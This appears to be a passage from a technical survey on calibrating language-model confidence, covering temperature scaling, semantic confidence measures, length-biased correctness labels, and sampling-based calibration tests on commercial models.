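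Adding up length-normalised probabilities over repeated samples causes another distortion because it counts each probability twice, once in how often an answer is sampled and again in the weight given to each copy. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.7 and "Lyon" with 0.3, each as a single token. Ten samples should contain about seven copies of "Paris" and three of "Lyon". Adding the probability of every copy gives 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 for "Paris" and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for "Lyon", so the confidence in "Paris" is 4.9 / 5.8 ≈ 0.84 instead of 0.7.

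### How temperature acts on a meaning

Temperature can change which meaning is most probable because it acts on each wording separately, whereas in a classifier it never changes which class is most probable. Suppose a model has two ways of answering Paris, each with probability 0.30, and one way of answering Lyon, with probability 0.40. The first token determines which of the three the model gives.

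| Temperature | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Paris | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Probability of Lyon | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

At low temperatures, the single most probable wording wins even though the other meaning has more total probability at temperature 1.

Researchers have usually set the sampling temperature by convention. Kuhn and colleagues used 0.5 because it balanced accuracy and variety in the samples and gave semantic entropy its highest AUROC in their tests. They did not test calibration, arguing that measures such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness) would require summing the probabilities of every possible wording of the right answer, which is intractable.

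Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, avoid this obstacle by rescaling the scores of the sampled groups to add up to 1. They then test whether the resulting confidences are calibrated and whether a fitted temperature improves them.

### Seven semantic confidence measures

Lamb and colleagues compare seven ways to score a group of answers. In the formulas below, n is the number of sampled answers in the group, ℓ is the length-normalised probability of one answer, and sums and products run over the group. The last two columns show the confidence in Paris in the example above, first when the Lyon answer is a single word and then when it is a sentence.

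| Measure | Score before rescaling | Lyon as a word | Lyon as a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical (E-SC) | n | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood-based (L-SC) | Σ ℓ | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Mean likelihood (ML-SC) | (Σ ℓ) / n | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Bayesian (B-SC) | n · Π ℓ | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tempered Bayesian (T-SC), α = 0.5 | (n · Π ℓ)^(1/α) | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Gibbs (G-SC), α = 0.5 | n · (Π ℓ)^α | 0.72 | 0.59 |
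| Internal consistency (IC-SC) | e^(−H) · Σ ℓ | 0.74 | 0.46 |

H is the entropy of a group's ℓ values after rescaling them to sum to 1. E-SC and L-SC come from earlier work on semantic entropy, and the other five are new.

When the Lyon answer is written as a sentence, four of the measures make Lyon the model's answer, although its raw probability is 0.05 and Paris's is 0.65. ML-SC makes this error because it ignores how many answers support each meaning. B-SC has a different weakness because it multiplies numbers below 1, so every additional answer lowers the product. If nine answers agree and one differs, and each has an ℓ of 0.8, B-SC gives the majority a confidence of 0.60, while counting gives 0.90.

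IC-SC penalises a group most when its answers have equal likelihoods, although Lamb and colleagues describe it as penalising groups whose answers have different likelihoods. Entropy is highest when the likelihoods are equal, so the penalty divides the score by n, which makes IC-SC identical to ML-SC.

On real samples from Llama, the measures differed much less than in this example. On one set of questions, the correlations between them were above 0.9 at both fixed temperatures but fell as low as 0.65 after temperature fitting.

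### Three ways to adjust the token probabilities

The study fits three kinds of correction to the logits z before computing any of these measures:

- **Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one number.
- **Adaptive temperature scaling** (ATS) uses a different temperature at each position. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, introduced it. An additional transformer layer reads the model's internal activations and predicts the temperature.
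- **Platt scaling** replaces each logit z_k with w_k z_k + b_k, so every token in the vocabulary has its own multiplier and offset. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 200,000 parameters.

Temperature scaling and ATS keep the order of the candidate tokens at each position, but Platt scaling can change it. Mattei and Loureiro prove that dividing the logits by a single temperature is the only linear correction that never changes the top choice. Any more flexible method that preserves the top choice must therefore be nonlinear, as ATS is.

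Lamb and colleagues fit each correction with two loss functions. One is the ordinary log loss on the tokens of the reference answer. The other is selective smoothing, from Xie and colleagues, which treats a token differently depending on whether the model's top choice matches the reference token y:

- if it matches, the loss is −(1 − α) ln p(y)
- if it doesn't, the loss is −(α / |V|) Σ_v ln p(v), summed over the whole vocabulary V

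The second line pushes the model towards a uniform distribution whenever its top choice is wrong, whereas log loss can push it towards a sharper one. Suppose a wrong token has probability 0.40, the reference token has 0.35, and 25 others have 0.01 each. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the log loss by raising the reference token to 0.43, but it also raises the wrong token to 0.56.

A disadvantage of selective smoothing is that it isn't a proper loss. With a two-token vocabulary, α = 0.5 and an accuracy of 80%, it is lowest at a confidence of 0.90 rather than 0.80. The result therefore depends on α, which Lamb and colleagues choose using separate validation examples.

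### Results on short answers

The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, three instruction-tuned models released in 2024. The questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real web searches) and SQuAD. For SQuAD, the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. Each combination of model and dataset has about 60,000 examples for fitting, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The researchers sample ten answers per question and use an entailment model to group them by meaning.

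Their main metric is adaptive calibration error (ACE), a version of ECE in which every bin contains the same number of predictions. The table shows ACE for E-SC, the counting measure. A lower ACE means better calibration.

| Questions | Model | Fixed, labelled 1.0 | Fixed, labelled 0.5 | Fitted temperature | Platt | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 (T = 1.26) | 0.078 | 0.084 |
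| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 (T = 1.80) | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 (T = 1.18) | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 (T = 2.00) | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 (T = 2.41) | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Natural Questions | Ministral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 (T = 1.70) | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 (T = 1.38) | 0.043 | 0.054 |
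| SQuAD | Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 (T = 1.75) | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| SQuAD | Ministral | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 (T = 1.09) | 0.090 | 0.112 |

A single fitted temperature gives the lowest error in five of the six cases without a passage, often by a wide margin. Qwen's ECE results closely match its ACE results. With the fitted temperature, both are 0.080 on TriviaQA and 0.155 on Natural Questions.

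On SQuAD, fitting the temperature made calibration worse than either fixed temperature for all three models. For Llama, E-SC's Brier score also got worse, from 0.051 or 0.056 at the fixed temperatures to 0.067. The models answered at least 94% of these questions correctly, so their high confidence was mostly justified, and spreading out their answers probably made them underconfident. The method likely failed here because it fits the temperature to reference tokens and doesn't directly optimise confidence in the meaning.

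On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the errors in the fixed-temperature column labelled 0.5 are much smaller than those in the column labelled 1.0. This is surprising because every fitted temperature in the table is above 1, which suggests that the models are overconfident at 1 and should be even more so at 0.5. Lamb and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

The simplest explanation is that the 0.5 and 1.0 labels are swapped. Ministral's TriviaQA results support this, because the fitted temperature was 1.00 for five of the seven measures, so those fitted results should match the ones labelled 1.0. For four of the five, the ACE instead matches the result labelled 0.5 to within 0.001. If the labels are swapped, the fitted temperature still has the lowest error in the same five cases, but it improves less on the unadjusted model. For Llama on TriviaQA, the error would fall to 0.049 from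 0.070 rather than from 0.184.

Discrimination improved in most cases. The next table shows the AUROC for Qwen of semantic entropy computed from counts. The researchers judged either an answer from the largest group or a separate greedy answer.

| Questions | Answer judged | Labelled 1.0 | Labelled 0.5 | Fitted | Platt | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | largest group | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.843 |
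| TriviaQA | greedy | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Natural Questions | largest group | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.746 | 0.759 |
| Natural Questions | greedy | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| SQuAD | largest group | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 0.665 | 0.579 |
| SQuAD | greedy | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.653 | 0.575 |

Lamb and colleagues recommend judging the largest group, because its answer and its uncertainty then come from the same distribution. But changing the temperature can change which group is largest, so those rows compare methods on different sets of right and wrong answers. The marking rule is also lenient, because it accepts the largest group if any of up to four answers checked from it is right. This gives large groups more chances to be marked right.

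The greedy answer is the same at every temperature, which makes the comparison cleaner. For this answer, the fitted temperature's gains over the setting labelled 0.5 are smaller, at 0.016 on TriviaQA, 0.009 on Natural Questions and 0.054 on SQuAD. On Natural Questions, the setting labelled 0.5 beat the fitted temperature for five of the seven measures. The claim that fitting consistently improves discrimination is therefore too strong, although the SQuAD gain is substantial.

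Varying the number of samples from 5 to 25 hardly changed the AUROC for Llama on Natural Questions. Calibration improved up to about ten samples and then levelled off.

### Whether flexible methods overfit filler words

Lamb and colleagues argue that ATS has enough parameters to reduce its loss by fitting common words and punctuation, which have little to do with whether an answer is right. They expect a single temperature to reflect the uncertainty of the whole answer because it can't treat those tokens separately. As evidence, they report that ATS often reached a training loss near zero but gave worse semantic confidence on test questions than the single temperature, which had a higher training loss.

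This is good evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show which tokens ATS overfitted. ATS can't move the reference token above a token with a higher logit, so the log loss at such a position is at least ln 2 = 0.69. An average loss near zero therefore means that the model already ranked most training tokens first. Those tokens could be filler, the predictable ends of names, or the marker that ends an answer. The prompts encouraged the models to write only the final answer, so there was probably little filler to overfit. A direct test would compare the fitted temperatures, or the changes in loss, on filler words and answer words.

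Xie and colleagues make the same observation about filler but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that each token needs its own temperature, because a single temperature fits the many filler tokens and leaves the few answer tokens overconfident. For example, suppose a model chooses between two options for each token, always with a confidence of 0.95, and is right on 95% of filler tokens but only 60% of answer tokens. If nine in ten tokens are filler, the best single temperature is 1.24, which lowers confidence on answer tokens only to 0.92. A temperature fitted to the answer tokens alone would be 7.3 and would lower their confidence to 0.60.

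Their results are consistent with this argument. They fitted all the methods to general instructions and responses, then used the mean token probability as the confidence in each free-form answer. The table shows the ECE.

| Questions | Model | No correction | One temperature | Platt | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B Chat | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen-7B Chat | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.254 |
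| TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B Chat | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B Chat | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.197 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B Chat | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.369 | 0.165 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-13B Chat | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.378 | 0.192 |

The comparison also favours ATS because Xie and colleagues trained it with selective smoothing but fitted the single temperature with log loss. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, ATS with selective smoothing reduced the ECE for Llama-2-7B to 0.125. With the worse of two alternative losses, ATS reduced it only to 0.226, compared with 0.270 for the single temperature, so some of the advantage comes from the loss function.

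The two studies may be compatible. Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature to short answers from the same dataset as the test questions, so most tokens mattered to the answer. Xie and colleagues fitted it to general responses, in which answer tokens are probably a small minority. The studies also used different models and different definitions of confidence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filler. But if the share of answer tokens is the main cause of the different results, a single temperature should work less well when fitted to long responses.

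### What happens with longer answers

Lamb and colleagues tested only short answers, and their fitted temperatures may not work on long ones, partly because temperature acts at every token and its effects multiply. Suppose an answer is a string of digits, and at each position the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right digit and 0.1 to one wrong digit.

| Temperature | Probability of the right answer, 1 digit | Probability of the right answer, 10 digits |
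|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

At a temperature of 2, the probability of the right answer falls by about a sixth for a one-digit answer and by more than four-fifths for a ten-digit answer. A temperature that corrects the confidence assigned to short answers can therefore make the confidence assigned to long ones far too low.

High temperatures also make unsuitable tokens more likely. If 10,000 such tokens share 0.1% of the probability equally at each step, a temperature of 1.5 raises their total to 18%. A 3-token answer then has a 44% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-token answer has a 98% chance.

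If every long answer forms its own group, temperature has no effect on the counts. Answers that follow a chain of reasoning may need their confidence raised rather than lowered, since *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that models were often underconfident on maths problems after reasoning.

One alternative is to apply the temperature to whole outputs. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, fine-tune a model to sample approximately from the resulting distribution. If the model matched that distribution exactly, the ranking of complete outputs by probability would stay the same at every temperature, which per-token scaling can't guarantee. The ranking of meanings could still change, as in the Paris and Lyon example, because the method tempers each wording separately. The paper reports better samples and a 10% improvement in accuracy on multiple-choice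 analogies, neither of which measures calibration.

*LitCab* (2023) adds a small trained component that predicts an offset for the model's logits and increases the parameter count by less than 2%. The paper also provides a benchmark of phrase, sentence and paragraph answers. In a comparison of seven open models, larger models within a family were generally better calibrated on phrases, but not necessarily on sentences or paragraphs. This is further evidence that calibration on short answers is a poor predictor of calibration on long ones.

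Another option is to predict correctness directly. *Confidence over Time* (2026) trains a separate model on responses labelled right or wrong to estimate the probability of correctness from the question and the response. It rejects sequence probability for long reasoning because that measure has a length bias. The separate model could learn how accuracy changes with length if the labelled responses cover the lengths that users will see.

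*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compares four confidence scores on long answers to scientific questions from seven datasets. One of them, claim-conditioned probability, groups the likely alternatives at each token by whether they agree with or contradict the text, so that synonyms do not lower the confidence. It then multiplies the token confidences, so a small remaining error at each token causes a large length bias. At 0.99 per token, a 300-token answer would have a confidence of 0.05.

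Scoring smaller units avoids much of this multiplication. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state a confidence from 0 to 10 for each sentence. Amit and colleagues calibrate the scores of separate parts of an output, such as lines.

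## Testing confidence scores when the correctness labels are imperfect

AUROC and ECE both need labels that mark each answer right or wrong. For open-ended answers, the labels come from a correctness function, which compares each answer with a reference answer. Kuhn and colleagues counted overlapping words, while Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4. Every such function makes mistakes, and if those mistakes depend on answer length, they can inflate the measured performance of a confidence score that also depends on length.

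### How word overlap rewards short answers

The usual measure of overlap is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Paris", an answer of n words that includes it has a precision of 1/n and a recall of 1, so F1 = 2/(n + 1). With a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer longer than five words counts as wrong.

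The table pairs four correct answers with four wrong ones of the same length.

| Words | Correct answer | F1 | Overlap label | Same answer with "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 1.00 | right | wrong |
| 3 | It is Paris | 0.50 | right | wrong |
| 6 | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | The capital city of the country of France is Paris | 0.18 | wrong | wrong |

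Length is unrelated to correctness in this example, so a score that ranks shorter answers higher has an AUROC of 0.5 against the true labels. Against the overlap labels, its AUROC is 0.83. A perfect score, with high confidence in every Paris answer and low confidence in every Lyon answer, has an AUROC of 1 against the true labels but also gets 0.83 against the overlap labels, so AUROC computed with the overlap labels can't distinguish the two scores.

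Label errors also distort measured calibration. Half of the eight answers are true, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is calibrated. But only a quarter of the answers are labeled "right", so the model looks overconfident by 25 percentage points.

### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what label errors do to AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

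measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1)

With a = b = 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both scores look worse than they are, but their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the labeling errors depend on the score. If the correctness function is more likely to mark a wrong answer correct when one score is high, the measured AUROC will be too high for that score but not necessarily for others.

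Even random labeling errors can distort a test of calibration. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to a set of answers, and 90% of them are right. If a grader flips 10% of the labels at random, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the model looks overconfident by 8 points. A score that gave these answers 82% confidence would look perfectly calibrated.

### How the rankings changed

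In their experiments, Santilli and colleagues varied only the correctness function. Four instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and SimpleQA in one brief sentence. The researchers compared eight confidence scores:

- sequence probability, length-normalised probability and mean token entropy
- entropy over wordings
- semantic entropy, with and without length normalisation
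- two probes, one trained on word-overlap labels and one on labels from a language model

They also tested answer length alone as a score. It was competitive with the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when a model judged the answers.

The correlations with length explain why. Sequence probability had a rank correlation of −0.9 with the number of tokens. The probe trained on word-overlap labels had a correlation of −0.7, and the probe trained on a model's judgements had none. The biased word-overlap labels had apparently taught the first probe to measure length. A correction such as UNCERTAINTY-LINE would have the same problem if it used such labels to fit the trend in quality.

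To find out which labels to trust, the researchers collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each range covers the four rounds of human judgements.

| Correctness function | Threshold | Correlation with length | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
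| ROUGE-L F1 (word overlap, in order) | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| SQuAD F1 (word overlap, any order) | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.17–0.21 |
| BERTScore (embeddings of words) | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SentenceBERT (embeddings of sentences) | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore (small model trained to check consistency) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.82–0.87 |
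| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | none | 0.0 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another round of human judgements | none | – | 0.83–0.86 |

The two model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5, a common choice in earlier studies, showed no agreement with people. When the reference is one word, an answer longer than three words can't reach 0.5, so nearly every full sentence is marked incorrect, even if it is correct. The threshold mislabels fewer answers when models respond in a word or two.

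The best threshold depends on the question set, so tuning it doesn't solve the problem. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L F1 agreed with human judgments much better at a threshold of 0.1 (0.41–0.47) than at 0.3 (0.07–0.09). On SimpleQA, agreement was better at 0.3 (0.38–0.48) than at 0.1 (0.10–0.13). ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because it ignores extra words, but it also accepts hedged answers such as "It is either Paris or Lyon".

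Santilli and colleagues recommend using models to judge answers and checking those judgements against human ones for each new task. Their own check covers answers from only one model, and the prompted judge belongs to the same family. The annotators also compared each answer with the reference instead of checking whether it was true, so they would miss mistakes in the reference. If the same model judges the answers and computes the confidence scores, its errors could affect both.

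### Several judges instead of one

A model judge's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, or simply from one run to the next. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that this variation gave an AUROC measured with a single judge a standard deviation of up to 0.04. By comparison, the average gain from MARS was 0.028, although two scores tested on the same labels share part of the error. To reduce this variation, they compute the AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

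They also measured how much a researcher could gain by picking the most favourable correctness function. The lowest token probability ranked among the top three of 14 measures in 13% of cases with the average over judges, and in 50% with the most favourable function. The figure rose from 38% to 69% for G-NLL and from 31% to 56% for answer length alone.

Some tests check correctness without reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems, where unit tests check the code, and writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. On the writing tasks, most model judges produced poor rankings of the confidence scores, because a valid text can differ completely from the reference. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, produced rankings that correlated with those from the program's check.

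Another test shuffles some of the words in a passage and checks whether uncertainty rises with the share of words moved. It needs no correctness labels, but it measures sensitivity to damaged input, and a model may still answer correctly after a mild shuffle.

They combined the results using Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. No method was best on every kind of task. They conclude that length normalisation was harmful almost everywhere except in the shuffling test, but their question-answering results don't fit this, since semantic entropy did much better there with length normalisation than without it.

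### Length bias in translation metrics

Translation researchers often grade outputs with neural metrics, which can also have a length bias. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested six metrics that grade a translation without a reference. They took professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors, and joined consecutive passages from the same document. Adding a correct passage to a correct translation shouldn't lower its quality, but all six metrics gave five passages a lower score than one, in every language. The drops ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. The standard human grading scheme deducts 4 points for a minor error.

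A second experiment compared shorter and longer translations of the same text. It kept only the 1,759 pairs in which two professional annotators both rated the versions equal. The table shows how often each metric gave the shorter version the better score, where 50% means no bias toward either length.

| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE (trained) | 56.4% | 51.9% |
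| CometKiwi (trained) | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL (trained) | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The trained metrics were biased towards shorter translations, two of the judges were nearly neutral, and Gemini was biased towards longer ones. A model judge can therefore have a length bias in either direction, although the judges in the question-answering tests had almost none.

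Zhang and colleagues trace the length penalty in MetricX to its training data, which contain few long translations without errors. Normalising for length during training largely removed the penalty. The bias is also weaker when a metric uses a reference translation.

If a grader penalises length, the sum of log probabilities should do better than the mean, because the sum penalises length too. Vashurin and colleagues found that the mean did better when MetricX was the grader. Shared length bias therefore doesn't explain that result, though it could have reduced the mean's advantage.

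### Measuring calibration from sampled meanings

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, propose a test of calibration that needs only text from the model. They call it Sem-ECE:

1. Sample several answers to each question and have a language model group them by meaning.
2. Take the most frequent meaning in one set of n samples as the model's answer.
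3. Use the share of samples with that meaning as the confidence. The first version, Sem₁, measures the share in the same n samples. The second, Sem₂, measures it in a separate, held-out set.
4. Grade the chosen meaning and compute the ECE over ten bins.

Sem₁, the usual estimate of semantic confidence, is too high on average. The most common meaning in a sample is often the most common partly by chance, so its share of that sample tends to overstate its probability. Measuring the share in held-out samples removes this bias but introduces a smaller error. When the meaning chosen from the first sample isn't the model's most probable one, the held-out share estimates the probability of a less likely meaning, so it is too low on average.

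The table shows both effects for a model that gives only two answers, Paris and Lyon, when three samples choose the winner.

| True shares | Paris wins | Average Sem₁ | Average Sem₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 65% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.74 |

In the second row, Sem₁ is too high by 0.16 and Sem₂ is too low by 0.07. In the third row, Sem₂ has the larger error, 0.06 compared with 0.04 for Sem₁. Held-out samples therefore don't always give the smaller bias.

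Wang and colleagues derive approximate formulas for larger samples when the top two meanings are close. Let Δ be the difference between their true shares, p the sum of those shares, and d = Δ / √(p/n). With φ and Φ as the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

bias of Sem₁ ≈ √(p/n) · [φ(d) − d · Φ(−d)]

bias of Sem₂ ≈ −√(p/n) · d · Φ(−d)

The two biases are equal in size at d = 0.61. With 50 samples and p close to 1, this corresponds to a difference of about 9 percentage points between the top two meanings. Sem₂ has the smaller bias only when the difference is smaller than that. When one meaning is clearly ahead, both biases are negligible.

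Taking more samples reduces the problem slowly. When two meanings are equally likely, Sem₁ is too high by 0.12 on average with the usual ten samples and by 0.06 with 50.

The negative bias of Sem₂ matters only when estimating the share of the model's most probable answer. The held-out share is an unbiased estimate of how often a new response would agree with the chosen answer.

### Results on five commercial models

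Wang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 without reasoning, and Mistral Large. The questions came from SimpleQA, PopQA (facts about obscure people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert-level questions). The researchers computed Sem₁ from all 50 answers. For Sem₂, they chose the answer from 25 and measured its share in the other 25, averaging over ten random splits. They compared both estimates with verbalised confidence, a percentage the model states in its answer. The last three columns show the ECE.

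| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Verbalised | Sem₁ | Sem₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| SimpleQA | Claude | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| SimpleQA | Grok | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| HLE | GPT | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| HLE | Claude | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
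| HLE | Gemini | 0.151 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| HLE | Grok | 0.069 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HLE | Mistral | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| PopQA | GPT | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| PopQA | Claude | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| PopQA | Gemini | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| PopQA | Grok | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
| PopQA | Mistral | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

Sem₂ had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 cases, and verbalised confidence had the lowest in the other three. Sem₁ and Sem₂ differed by at most 0.02, which is much smaller than the overconfidence both revealed. On SimpleQA, Claude's average Sem₁ confidence was 0.835, but its accuracy was 0.482. The model often repeated the same wrong answer.

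A lower ECE also doesn't mean an estimate is closer to the truth. Suppose the model in the third row of the Paris and Lyon table is right 60% of the time. Its true confidence of 0.80 is then too high by 0.20. The measured excess is 0.24 with Sem₁ and 0.14 with Sem₂, so Sem₂ makes the model look better calibrated but is further from the true excess. When a model is overconfident, any method that lowers its confidence a little will reduce the ECE.

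The comparison with verbalised confidence is also flawed, because the researchers recorded a confidence of 100% when they couldn't find a percentage in an answer. This probably raised the ECE of verbalised confidence for overconfident models. GPT-5.4 also grouped the answers of all five models, including its own. If it tends to put long answers with the same meaning in separate groups, and the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, Sem-ECE will have the shared length bias that it might seem to avoid.

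### Access to token probabilities

Sampling is often the only option with commercial models, because providers increasingly withhold token probabilities, or "logprobs". OpenAI's documentation for *Create chat completion* says that support for request settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. According to developers in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, logprobs have been unavailable for reasoning models since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that most GPT-5 models return, which says that reasoning models don't support logprobs.

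There are exceptions. A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* (January 2026) that GPT-5.1 returns token probabilities with reasoning switched off, unless the request also requires a fixed output format. A user confirms in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that the older GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering, accepts requests for the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models, but its September 2025 documentation lists the logprobs setting as ignored. According to a newer version of the page, most unsupported settings produce no error, so a developer may not notice that the setting had no effect. Google's similar interface for Gemini didn't support logprobs either, according to a reply in the thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* on Google's developer forum. Both cases concern only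 the OpenAI-compatible interfaces, and each company's own interface may differ.

Anthropic's compatible interface also limits sampling to one answer per request and a maximum temperature of 1. All the temperatures that Lamb and colleagues fitted for the counting measure were above 1, so a developer couldn't use them there.

### What a sound test reports

A test needs measures of both calibration and discrimination. Wang and colleagues used only ECE, so their results don't show how well any of the three scores separates correct answers from wrong ones.

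Breaking results down by answer length can expose a bias that the confidence scores and correctness labels share. In the Paris and Lyon example with eight answers, comparing only answers of the same length reduces the AUROC of the word count from 0.83 to 0.5 and restores the AUROC of the perfect confidence score to 1. It also shows that the overlap labels mark every answer of six or more words wrong. Including answer length as a baseline score is an even simpler check, since a method that can't beat it may be measuring little besides length.

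A second correctness function is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, as ROUGE-L recall and a model judge probably do. If the two functions rank the confidence scores differently, people should read the answers on which the functions disagree.

Human checks should also cover each range of answer lengths, because high overall agreement can hide errors concentrated in one range. If a judge mislabels 5% of answers, all of them among the longest fifth, it gets a quarter of those long answers wrong. A random sample of 450 answers would include about 90 long ones, enough to reveal the problem if the researchers report them separately.

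## Confidence for each claim in a long answer

A long answer is often partly right, like the earlier example about Marie Curie, written here as three sentences:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the chemistry prize in 1911. She died in 1943.

Suppose a long answer about a woman states five facts, and only the year of her death is wrong. A single confidence for that answer could mean either the share of facts that are right or the chance that the whole text is free of errors. For this reason, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that long answers need more than one number.

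Choosing one of the two meanings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one model gets 80% of the facts right in every biography, while another writes a perfect biography four times out of five and an entirely false one the fifth time. Both have an expected score of 0.8, but someone who needs an error-free text will never get one from the first.

### Confidence as a distribution over grades

Huang and colleagues grade each answer on a scale such as 0 to 5 and ask how much confidence the model has in each grade. They treat correctness as a distribution as well, because graders can disagree about the quality of a long text. They estimate the model's confidence in two ways:

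- **Repeated self-grading:** the model grades its own answer several times without seeing a reference answer. The share of gradings at each level is the confidence in that level.
- **Pairwise consistency:** a program or model measures how similar the answer is to each of several resampled answers. The similarity scores, kept separate instead of averaged, form the distribution.

Their main metric, ECE-M, computes a calibration error for each grade s and weights it by how often that grade occurs:

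ECE-M = Σ_s P(Y = s) · ECE(s)

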